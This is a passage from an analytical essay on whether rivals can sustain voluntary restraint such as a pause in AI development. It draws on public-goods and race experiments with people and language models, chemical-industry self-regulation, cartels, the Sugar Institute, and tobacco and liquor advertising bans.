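Talking therefore helped a great deal, even without fines. When players could fine each other but not talk, they willingly paid 5 to 20 cents to fine someone else 10 to 80 cents, but this achieved almost nothing because the fees and fines used up everything the group gained. Some heavy users of the pool also took "blind revenge" on light users, whom they suspected of having fined them.

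Repeated talk did allow some enforcement, however. Players could tell from the group total that someone had cheated, though not who, and they complained at the next meeting. One said that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". Cheats usually returned to the agreed level after such complaints, and nobody used anything like grim trigger.

The 93% in the table comes from only four groups. Six groups of experienced players could design their own fines, but two did not agree on any. Those two might have done badly even with fines, since people who cannot agree on a rule may be less cooperative to begin with.

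Later studies of shared resources have mostly found that talk works better than punishment. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* found that punishment by other players did not increase cooperation, whether or not players could also talk, while informal agreements helped significantly. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes an experiment by a team that included Ostrom, in which players gathered tokens in a simple computer world and communication was more effective than penalties.

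### Paying to punish free riders

Punishment alone worked much better in a different game. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put 112 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round. For every token a student put into a common project, each of the four received 0.4 tokens, so contributing a token cost the giver 0.6 tokens and earned the group 1.6 in total. Everyone knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, so selfish players should have contributed nothing from the start.

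In one version, students saw what the others had contributed and could then assign them penalty points. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. Some students stayed in the same group throughout, and others joined a new one every round. The students' average contributions, in tokens, were as follows.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
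|---|---|---|
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

When punishment was possible, 82.5% of the students in stable groups contributed everything they had in the last round, whereas most of the same students gave nothing in the last round without it. Cooperation under punishment therefore did not unravel as theory predicts for a pause with a known end date. The reason seems to be that many people will punish others even at a loss to themselves, and selfish players expect this. In a further test by Fehr and Gächter, students punished each other even though no two ever met twice and punishing could not benefit them later.

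Groups that could punish earned about 40% less in the first round than groups that could not. Those with stable membership came out ahead from the fourth round, but those with changing members took until the ninth. A company that has to explain its results every quarter might give up on such a system before seeing any gain.

Punishment alone worked here but not in the shared pool, probably because everyone could see what the right contribution was. The group does best if everyone gives everything, so players can tell who has fallen short without discussing it. In the shared pool, players had to work out that the best total was 36 tokens and then divide it. If this explanation is right, penalties without much prior negotiation might support a complete halt to large training runs, but pacing them would need an agreement on how fast is too fast.

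In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether people would choose to live under such penalties. Before each of 30 rounds, 84 students chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Only about a third chose the group with sanctions at first. By the end, more than 90% chose it and contributed nearly everything they could, while contributions in the other group had fallen almost to zero.

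This is encouraging for a voluntary agreement with penalties, but the students had a reason to join that AI companies would not have in a pause. Each group kept the proceeds of its own project, so a student who avoided the sanctions also lost the benefits of other people's cooperation. An AI company that refuses to join a pause still benefits from the safety that the others' restraint brings, and it gains ground on them.

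### Repetition and mistakes

Experimenters simulate a discount factor by ending a game at random, so a constant 75% chance of another round corresponds to a discount factor of 0.75. In a 2018 survey, Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette pooled data from many of these prisoner's dilemma experiments. Cooperation was more common when the threat of later defection could sustain it in equilibrium, in line with the folk theorem, but many players still defected in those games. Cooperation rates were high only when cooperating was worthwhile even for someone quite unsure whether the other player would cooperate.

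Under the basic payoffs, restraint is possible once the chance of another round reaches 50%. At 55%, however, a player choosing between grim trigger and always defecting must be at least 69% sure that the other has chosen grim trigger for grim trigger to be the better choice. At 75%, being 20% sure is enough. Dal Bó and Fréchette's results suggest that people would cooperate much more at 75% than at 55%, although cooperation is theoretically possible at both.

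The payoff for pausing alone, S, therefore matters more in practice than the condition for sustaining a pause implies. With a 75% chance of another round, lowering S from 0 to −4 would raise the required confidence from 20% to 56%.

In most of these games, players knew what their partner had chosen. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber added random errors in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). In their main treatments, the computer reversed one move in eight at random, and players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. After each round, there was a seven in eight chance of another.

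Two well-meaning players using grim trigger would have had about an 88% chance of an accidental breakdown in cooperation within eight rounds. When the rewards for cooperation were high enough, many participants instead waited for two or three defections before retaliating, and then gave their partner another chance. Such strategies also earned well.

AI companies watching for secret training runs would face the same uncertainty. Patient companies would avoid racing in response to every surprisingly good model, but a cheat could break the agreement once or twice without being punished, which is dangerous if one violation is enough for a decisive lead.

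### An AI race between people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports on 340 people who played an online race game in pairs. Each player acted as a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development every round. A Safe choice moved the company 1 step forward, and an Unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff. If both players chose Safe, they got 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6.

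The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on there was a 20% chance after each round that it would end. Whoever was ahead won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Only a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of the player's choices that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

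In a race of nine rounds, the average length, these rules give the following expected earnings per player.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At the two higher levels, both players would do far better if neither ever chose Unsafe. But a single Unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize from a rival who always chooses Safe, and at a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback. Each player is therefore tempted to be slightly more reckless than the other, much as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

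From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the rates were about the same. At 90%, a player who chose Unsafe 56% of the time and won had about an even chance of losing everything. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict these choices.

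The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's choice in the previous round. If the rival had chosen Unsafe, the odds that the player would choose it too roughly doubled. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both had chosen Safe, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Domingos and Han found these patterns only by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns do not establish cause and effect.

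The players could not talk or make agreements, and they could punish each other only by choosing Unsafe themselves. The experiment is therefore closer to Ostrom's groups before they could talk than to a pause. Domingos and Han suggest testing commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns next.

### The same race between AI models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same race, each against a copy of itself (*Humans Are More Diverse*, August 2026). Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. People chose it 56% of the time, and Google's three Gemini models between 73% and 83%.

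The models also responded differently to risk. These are the shares of Unsafe choices by people and by the five models for which Pham and colleagues give a full breakdown.

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
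| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is the closest to the human average in this table, but it hardly reacted to the rival's last move, which is mostly what people reacted to. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. In both cases this comes close to the best joint result, which is easier to reach when the rival is a copy that reasons the same way, an advantage two companies cannot count on.

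People also differed from one another far more than copies of a model did. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to sort 760 players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 player fell into one of two.

Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that asked a model whether to keep a pause might therefore get the answer its prompt implied.

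It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Most of the seven were also small and cheap, so their choices are weak evidence of how the most capable models would play.

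Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with group size. But each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races, and adding players also changed the payoffs, so this is weak evidence against the theory that larger groups find restraint harder.

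### From students to companies

Critics of laboratory evidence often point to its small groups and student participants. Group size matters less here because frontier AI has few leading companies. Six signed the White House accord, and Ostrom's groups had eight members. Some experiments also went beyond students. Domingos and Han recruited people of about 46 nationalities online, and they too tended to match what their partner did. Executives may still be more competitive than students or online recruits because they reached their positions by beating rivals.

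Small stakes are a more serious problem. Fehr and Gächter's students earned about $34 on average, and players in the AI race could earn a bonus of at most £5. The most important factor, though, is how much a player can gain by cheating compared with cooperating. When Ostrom's players had 25 tokens instead of 10, they broke their agreements more than twice as often, and talking earned them 62% of the possible gain instead of nearly all of it. Even then, no player could gain so much by cheating in one round that the others were unable to respond in the next. A company that expects AI to bring a permanent lead could be far more tempted to cheat than any player in these experiments.

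People who cooperate can also be punished. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, students who contributed more than average received some penalty points, though far fewer than free riders did. Some students may have punished them by mistake or to get ahead. Others may have wanted revenge because they had been punished earlier and guessed that the high contributors were responsible. AI companies could take similar revenge by accusing a rival they suspected of reporting them.

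The largest difference may be that people in these experiments act on their own feelings, while directors who answer to shareholders have less freedom to do so. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 other students to imagine meeting someone who had contributed 2 tokens when the rest had given 14 to 18. Their median anger was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Such anger probably explains why people punish even when they cannot gain from it.

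Promises may also bind companies less than they bind people. Ostrom's players had made their promises in person, a few minutes earlier, to people they would face again after the next round. A chief executive who promises a pause may feel just as bound, but the board can appoint a successor who made no such promise.

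## Statistical studies of self-regulation and cartels

Economists can check whether companies keep their promises when someone else has recorded what they did. The best-studied case is Responsible Care, a program the US chemical industry started in 1989. Members promised to keep reducing their pollution, and the government was already collecting figures on toxic emissions from each plant. Members didn't promise to stop making chemicals, so Responsible Care is closer to pacing than to a pause.

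### What the chemical companies promised

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share who viewed the industry favorably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded by making every member adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

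These practices included no emissions targets. As King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result.

According to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, there was no deadline at first, and only a consultant who added up the results knew how each company was doing. From 1996, the association gave a committee the names of companies that were falling behind, and the committee urged them to do more. An association board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure, but the association says it never expelled any.

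### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and line of business. Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to pollute more than others in the same line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than nonmembers. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, but only nonmembers began improving faster after 1990.

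When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, members' slower progress was no longer statistically significant. This test had little data to draw on, because few companies joined or left Responsible Care during the period. Members may also have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the program did not help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

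A harder problem is that companies chose whether to join. Those that expected trouble cutting their pollution may have been keener to join, and they would have improved slowly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by using pressures on a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. For example, strict rules in New Jersey might make it cheaper for Dow Chemical to join Responsible Care, but would not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If that plant's pollution still differs from that of similar plants owned by nonmembers, membership is a likely reason.

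By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase offset more than three years of progress at that rate. The size of this effect is uncertain, however. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found increases of 7% to 9% in air pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the analysis.

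King and Lenox suggest that a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution because membership can act as a "smoke screen". If clean and dirty companies belong to the same program, outsiders have more trouble telling them apart, and a dirty company faces less pressure to improve. The chemical companies also wanted to protect the industry's reputation, which they could do by changing public opinion without changing their emissions. Signing an unverified pause might similarly reduce the pressure to regulate AI companies, whether or not they slowed down.

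Responsible Care did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Matching members with similar nonmembers instead lowered the estimate to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% of the same baseline. Perhaps members took the safety rules more seriously because an explosion can destroy the company's own plant and is easy to trace to the company, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people and is hard to trace.

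If this explanation is right, companies are more likely to keep promises that protect them from their own mistakes. A company might therefore keep a pledge not to deploy a model it cannot control, but break a pledge to slow down for the sake of the industry.

### What the auditors checked

In 2002, the association announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member. It told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that it had replaced its old codes with a modernized management system. Certification began in 2005, and members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007.

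Some earlier evidence suggested that outside checks matter. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides compared more than 30,000 firms inside and outside voluntary environmental programs, as Environmental Protection (2008) reported in *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations*. Nonparticipants' environmental performance was 7.7% better than that of participants, and 24% better than that of participants who monitored themselves.

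Third-party certification seems to have made little difference to Responsible Care. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

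The most likely reason is that, according to a 2013 draft of the emissions study, a company had to show auditors that it had a system for setting environmental goals and assessing its progress, but did not have to reach any particular level of emissions. An auditor of an AI pause could make the same mistake by confirming that a company had a pause policy and a committee to oversee it, without checking what its computers were doing.

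Management audits sometimes work. The 2013 draft cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified plants cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programs and found that programs with more rigorous governance did more to improve participants' environmental performance. The null result for Responsible Care is therefore a reason to look closely at what auditors measure rather than to do without them.

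In *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025), the American Chemistry Council reported that its members had reduced their sulfur oxide emissions intensity by 39% since 2017. But this figure can't show that Responsible Care caused the improvement without a comparison to nonmembers. In the 1990s, nonmembers also improved, and they did so faster than members.

### Who joins when members can be expelled

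Expulsion might improve a program by changing which companies join it. Lenox and Jennifer Nash tested this in 2003 by comparing four trade association programs, using data on more than 4,000 firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) summarizes the results. Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programs, and cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Only the programs that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

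To see how this could happen, suppose the reputation gained from membership is worth 3 to a firm. Keeping the promise costs a clean firm 1 and a dirty firm 5. A firm that ignores its promise has an even chance of expulsion. If expelled, it loses the benefit of membership and a further 4 from the disgrace.

| | Clean firm | Dirty firm |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |
| Join and keep the promise | 2 | −2 |
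| Join and ignore it, no expulsions | 3 | 3 |
| Join and ignore it, expulsions possible | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Without expulsions, both firms join and neither keeps its promise. With them, the clean firm joins and keeps its promise, while the dirty firm stays out. The dirty firm stays out only because expulsion brings disgrace. If an expelled firm were no worse off than one that had never joined, ignoring the promise would still be worth 1.5 on average, and the dirty firm would join and risk expulsion.

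Lenox and Nash had only four programs to compare, and the programs differed in other ways too. Lenox describes the link with expulsion as speculation. If the link is real, a long list of signatories may indicate a weak pause, because companies that intend to ignore the pause have no reason to refuse to sign.

Expelling a polluter makes membership a better guide to which companies are clean, but it doesn't stop the pollution. In a pause, the company most determined to race is the one that most needs restraining, and expulsion leaves it outside the agreement. Expulsion therefore helps only if customers, investors or governments then treat the expelled company badly enough that it would rather comply.

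### Self-regulation under a regulator

The US nuclear industry had a regulator that could shut down plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry's companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, considered it highly successful and called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The nuclear companies also had less to gain by cheating, since government regulation limited competition between them.

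Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied this combination across many industries in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Some plants had joined a federal program under which companies looked for, reported and corrected their own violations in return for lower penalties. Short and Toffel wanted to know which plants then improved.

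Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. This fits the assurance problem described earlier, since a company that knows its rivals are also being inspected has less reason to fear that it is complying alone. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through, so a program that relies on self-policing works worst for the companies that most need it.

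Short and Toffel also found that plants were more likely to keep the commitment if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions from regulators, which does not fit a simple model of penalties. Threats may weaken managers' own sense of obligation, or regulators may threaten mainly the companies least willing to comply. Either way, inspecting everyone closely seems to support voluntary restraint better than threatening a company until it volunteers. Short and Toffel still concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

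### How long cartels last

Cartel members are more tempted to cheat than the chemical companies were, because a chemical company that cut its pollution did not usually lose its market to a rival. Members of a cartel agree to compete less, usually by keeping prices high, and any of them can gain customers by secretly charging less. Because cartels are illegal in most countries, a member whose partners cheat cannot sue them. Cartels therefore probably provide the closest large body of evidence on whether rivals can restrain themselves without help from the courts.

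In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed decades of research on this question. Cartels lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed within a year, and some survived for decades. Chance alone would produce some of this variation. If every cartel had the same constant risk of collapse and lasted five years on average, about 18% would still end within a year and 14% would last more than ten.

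Cheating mattered less than most of the models above imply. Levenstein and Suslow found that disagreements over a cartel's terms were much more likely to undermine it than secret cheating was. These disagreements troubled nearly every cartel in their case studies and ended about a quarter of the cartel episodes. New competitors and changes in the market were also serious threats.

An AI pause would face similar disagreements. Suppose companies agreed to limit the computing power used in each training run, and one of them then found an algorithm that needed half as much. The others would want a lower limit, while that company would want to keep its advantage. The pause could collapse even if no company had cheated.

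Levenstein and Suslow later studied modern international cartels in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011). They found that cartels were less likely to break up if they had a plan for compensating members when demand changed, and more likely to break up if they retaliated against suspected cheats. This does not prove that retaliation destroys cartels, since members probably retaliate when a cartel is already in trouble. Threats that deterred all cheating also don't appear in the data, because they never had to be carried out. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few price wars are a sign of a healthy agreement.

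These figures come from cartels that left evidence. Some older cartels were legal and kept records, but most modern ones are known because authorities caught them. Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard estimated in 1991 that the US government had at most a 13% to 17% chance of catching a price-fixing conspiracy in any given year. The average duration could be too high, because a cartel that collapses after a few months may never attract attention. It could be too low, because the most careful cartels may never be caught and because prosecutors ended many of the others before the members disagreed. Five years is therefore a poor estimate of how long a legal pause would last, though the research shows that rivals can sometimes restrain themselves for a long time.

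### How the Sugar Institute handled cheating

*Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001), by David Genesove and Wallace Mullin, uses detailed notes from the weekly meetings of the Sugar Institute to study how one such agreement worked. Companies that refined nearly all the cane sugar in the United States formed the institute in the late 1920s, and it operated until the Supreme Court ruled against many of its practices in 1936.

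The institute's members agreed to announce their prices openly and give no secret discounts, and they standardized many other business practices. The institute did not set prices or limit production. A refiner could still cut its price, but its rivals would know at once and could match it. In terms of the repeated games above, the rules shortened the detection lag, so a price cut brought in few extra customers before rivals responded.

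Members used the meetings to decide how the rules applied to new situations and to adjust them when they worked badly. A refiner that wanted to do something unusual could explain it beforehand, so the others would not mistake it for cheating. If a member heard that a rival had given a secret discount, it could raise the matter at a meeting, and the members could investigate.

Refiners did sometimes cheat, but the others retaliated only in limited ways, typically by offering the same concession, and did not abandon the whole agreement as they would have under grim trigger. Because they could ask questions first, they did not have to start a price war whenever the market looked suspicious, as firms do in Green and Porter's theory. Ostrom's players handled cheats in much the same way, by complaining at the next meeting, though the refiners had far more money at stake.

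AI companies could copy parts of this arrangement. They could announce large training runs in advance and meet regularly to discuss any result that seemed to break the agreement. A company with a surprisingly good model could then explain to an auditor that the model came from a better algorithm rather than a forbidden training run, though this would help little unless someone could check the explanation.

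### Advantages that rivals cannot take back

The refiners could be patient because a price cut did little lasting damage. A rival could match it within days, and customers who had left could come back. If an AI company secretly trains a more capable model, its rivals can resume their own work, but the cheater keeps the model and what it learned from building it.

In the earlier grim trigger example, with a discount factor of 0.9, keeping a pause was worth 30 and breaking it only 14, because the cheat got just 1 in every period after the first. If the cheat's head start instead gave it more than about 2.8 in each later period, cheating would pay, even though its rivals respond after a single period and never forgive it. A lead that rivals never close can therefore be enough to make cheating pay, even if it isn't decisive.

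## Advertising restraint in tobacco and liquor

An advertiser seldom gains a lasting lead by breaking an agreement, because rivals can respond with their own campaigns. Restraint should therefore be easier to sustain in advertising than in AI research. Two American industries have tried it. Distillers kept their advertisements off radio and television for decades, although no law required it. Cigarette companies tried to regulate their own advertising, then offered to withdraw it from radio and television together, and finally did so because Congress required it.

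### When advertising is a prisoner's dilemma

Advertising can take customers from other brands, or it can enlarge the market by attracting new customers and persuading existing ones to buy more. Stoller (2026), in *Impact of Tobacco Advertising Restrictions in Switzerland*, calls the second possibility the market expansion hypothesis. If advertising mostly moves customers between brands, the firms may be in a prisoner's dilemma.

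Suppose two cigarette companies share a market that yields 100 in profit before advertising costs, and a campaign costs 10. They split this profit equally if both advertise or neither does. If only one advertises, it gets 70 of the 100.

| | B stops advertising | B advertises |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops advertising** | 50, 50 | 30, 60 |
| **A advertises** | 60, 30 | 40, 40 |

Each company does better by advertising whatever the other does, but both would gain 10 if neither advertised.

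This result holds only if campaigns win many customers from rivals and create few new ones. If a lone campaign moved only 5 in sales from one company to the other, it wouldn't cover its cost, and each company would stop without any agreement. If two campaigns raised the market from 100 to 130, each company would earn 55 with advertising and 50 without it, so neither would want both to stop. At a market of 120, the extra sales would just pay for the advertising.

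Firms may also gain from advertising restraint because it weakens price competition. *Equilibrium Transition from Loss-Leader Competition* (Hao, 2025) studied Chile's three pharmacy chains, whose advertisements comparing prices had helped drive prices below cost. Weeks after new restrictions ended those advertisements, the chains began jointly raising the prices of 220 medicines. Hao estimates that customers became much less sensitive to price, so undercutting a rival was no longer profitable. The chains gained mostly at their customers' expense.

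### The cigarette companies' code

In January 1964, a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking was a health hazard. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive advertising, wanted warnings on cigarette packages and in advertisements. Under pressure from the FTC, nine companies formed Cigarette Advertising Code, Inc. and chose former New Jersey governor Robert Meyner to run it, as Time's *Tobacco: Tar Czar* reported that year.

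As written, the code was much stronger than Responsible Care. Time reported that the code's administrator could not have any connection with the industry or own its stocks. He would have an absolute veto over all advertising, and a company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $100,000. Time said that athletes such as the golfer Arnold Palmer might disappear from cigarette advertisements.

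But the companies had given the administrator this power by agreement, so a company could escape it by resigning, and some members later left. The code also regulated the content of advertisements but not their number, so it did not limit the expensive part of the rivalry. In *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (1979), the political scientist Gideon Doron calculated that the industry spent over $60 million more a year on advertising in 1964–71 than in 1956–63, a 50% increase.

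The code may still have helped the companies politically. In 1965, Congress overruled part of the FTC's plan and required warnings only on packages, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher.

### Leaving the air together

From 1968, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, required stations that carried cigarette commercials to give time to the case against smoking as well. *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking* puts the requirement at one anti-smoking message for every four cigarette commercials. Doron values the free airtime at $50 million a year.

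In the example above, suppose each company's campaign triggers messages that shrink the market by 5. If both companies advertise, they earn 35 each instead of 40. But a company that advertises alone still earns 56.5, more than the 50 it would earn if both stopped. The messages make shared restraint more valuable, but they don't make it easier for one company to stop alone.

In his dissent in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971), a federal case about the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising, Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that before the ban, cigarette companies "could not stop advertising for fear of losing their competitive position", even though every dollar they spent put more anti-smoking messages on the air.

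Regulators were also threatening to act. In 1969, the Federal Communications Commission proposed a rule against broadcasting cigarette commercials, and the FTC was again considering warnings in advertisements. On July 22, Joseph Cullman of Philip Morris told a Senate subcommittee that the companies would stop advertising on radio and television by September 1970, or at the end of 1969 if broadcasters released them from their contracts. MTSU's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969* confirms the date of his testimony. Cullman asked for protection from antitrust law, because an agreement among rivals to stop advertising could count as an illegal restraint of trade.

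Broadcasters earned about $225 million a year from the commercials and wanted to phase them out over several years, according to Time's *Tobacco: The Dike Breaks*. They opposed the antitrust exemption. Instead of granting it, Congress passed the *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969*, which became law on April 1, 1970, and made it illegal to advertise cigarettes on radio or television after January 1, 1971. The companies' proposed withdrawal date was about three months earlier.

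The maximum fine under the act was $10,000, a tenth of the maximum under the code, but the law was much harder to escape. No company could resign from it, it covered firms that did not yet exist, and courts could order a violator to stop. Broadcasters also had their own reason to refuse cigarette commercials, because they needed federal licenses.

The act also benefited the industry by preventing states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds and by stopping the FTC from acting on its proposed warnings until July 1971. Six radio companies sued to overturn the ban, but the court upheld it by two votes to one.

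### What the cigarette companies gained

Investors had expected the companies to profit. Doron cites a 1968 report by the brokerage Smith, Barney, which estimated that ending broadcast commercials that year would have raised earnings per share by about 25% at R. J. Reynolds and by over 60% at Liggett and Myers and at P. Lorillard. If these estimates were roughly right, the companies stood to earn far more if they all stopped broadcast advertising than if they all continued.

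The actual savings were smaller because the companies moved much of the money into newspapers and magazines. Doron reports that total advertising spending fell by $80 million from 1970 to 1971. Broadcasters had been receiving $225 million, so nearly two-thirds of that money seems to have gone into other advertising.

Even these savings may not have lasted. Doron thought that spending stayed well below its 1964–71 average for the next five years. But Qi's *The impact of advertising regulation on industry* (2013) found that it fell sharply after the ban and then passed its earlier level within five years. Qi's figures are probably better, since they draw on confidential company data that tobacco litigation made public (Qi 2011, an earlier version of the paper). In Qi's model, 74% of the recovery came from how competition in the industry developed over time and 26% from learning, presumably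 about how to use the remaining media.

The companies could still have profited if the ban weakened competition. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, compared several measures of competition before and after the ban, concluded that it reduced competition, and found that industry profits rose. Studies of tobacco companies' share prices are mixed. One from 1988 supports Eckard's finding on profits, while two from the 1990s found no gain.

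Most of the evidence suggests that the broadcast advertising ban protected existing cigarette companies from new competitors. Six firms already had more than 99% of the market, and Doron argued that a newcomer could hardly launch a national brand without television. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers were more likely to keep buying the same brand after the ban, which would also make it harder for new companies to enter. According to Stoller's summary of Qi's work, the market became more concentrated. An AI pause could similarly protect the companies that were ahead when it began.

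### Did the commercials create smokers?

Tobacco executives said that commercials only led smokers to switch brands. They had an obvious reason to say so, but some independent evidence supports them. According to *Cigarette Advertising and Public Policy* (Johnson, 1988), the economist James Hamilton concluded in 1972 that the 1971 advertising ban had not significantly reduced total demand for cigarettes. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) found that advertising had no significant effect on demand before or after 1971, though it had stimulated competition before the ban.

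Other studies find that advertising does enlarge the market. In Qi's data, advertising was correlated with a higher smoking rate before the ban but not afterward. Stoller compared Swiss cantons that banned tobacco billboards at different times and found that the bans lowered smoking rates by up to 0.9 percentage points, a relative drop of about 3%. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.4 points. Saffer and Chaloupka estimate in *Tobacco Advertising* that a comprehensive set of bans can reduce consumption by 6.3%. The bans may work better together because a company can't simply move its advertising elsewhere.

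Effects of this size matter for public health but would have been too small to make the commercials profitable for the industry as a whole. Doron puts the profit on a pack of cigarettes at about 1.5 cents. If that was also true in 1969, the 26 billion packs Americans smoked that year earned the companies about $400 million, after they had spent about $250 million on broadcast advertising. Ending that advertising would then have reduced their joint profits only if it accounted for more than about 38% of sales. The companies could therefore have been in a prisoner's dilemma even though their advertising created some new smokers.

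The ban also removed most anti-smoking messages, because stations no longer had cigarette commercials to balance. Doron and Judge Wright both thought this was why smoking recovered. Consumption per person had fallen by 2.6% a year while the messages were on the air, and total sales rose by an average of 2.5% a year in the five years after the ban.

But Wright's dissent dates the end of the commercials to January 1970, a year too early. Total consumption fell from 549.2 billion cigarettes in 1967 to 528.9 billion in 1969, then rose to 536.4 billion in 1970, when both the commercials and the messages were still running, so something else must have started the recovery. Doron also attributes part of the later growth to low-tar cigarettes, because people smoked more of them to get the same amount of nicotine. The loss of the messages probably helped the industry, but these figures can't show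 how much.

### How the distillers stayed off the air

Distillers restrained their advertising without a law for much longer. They stayed off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, as Thomas Hemphill recounts in the policy magazine Regulation (1998).

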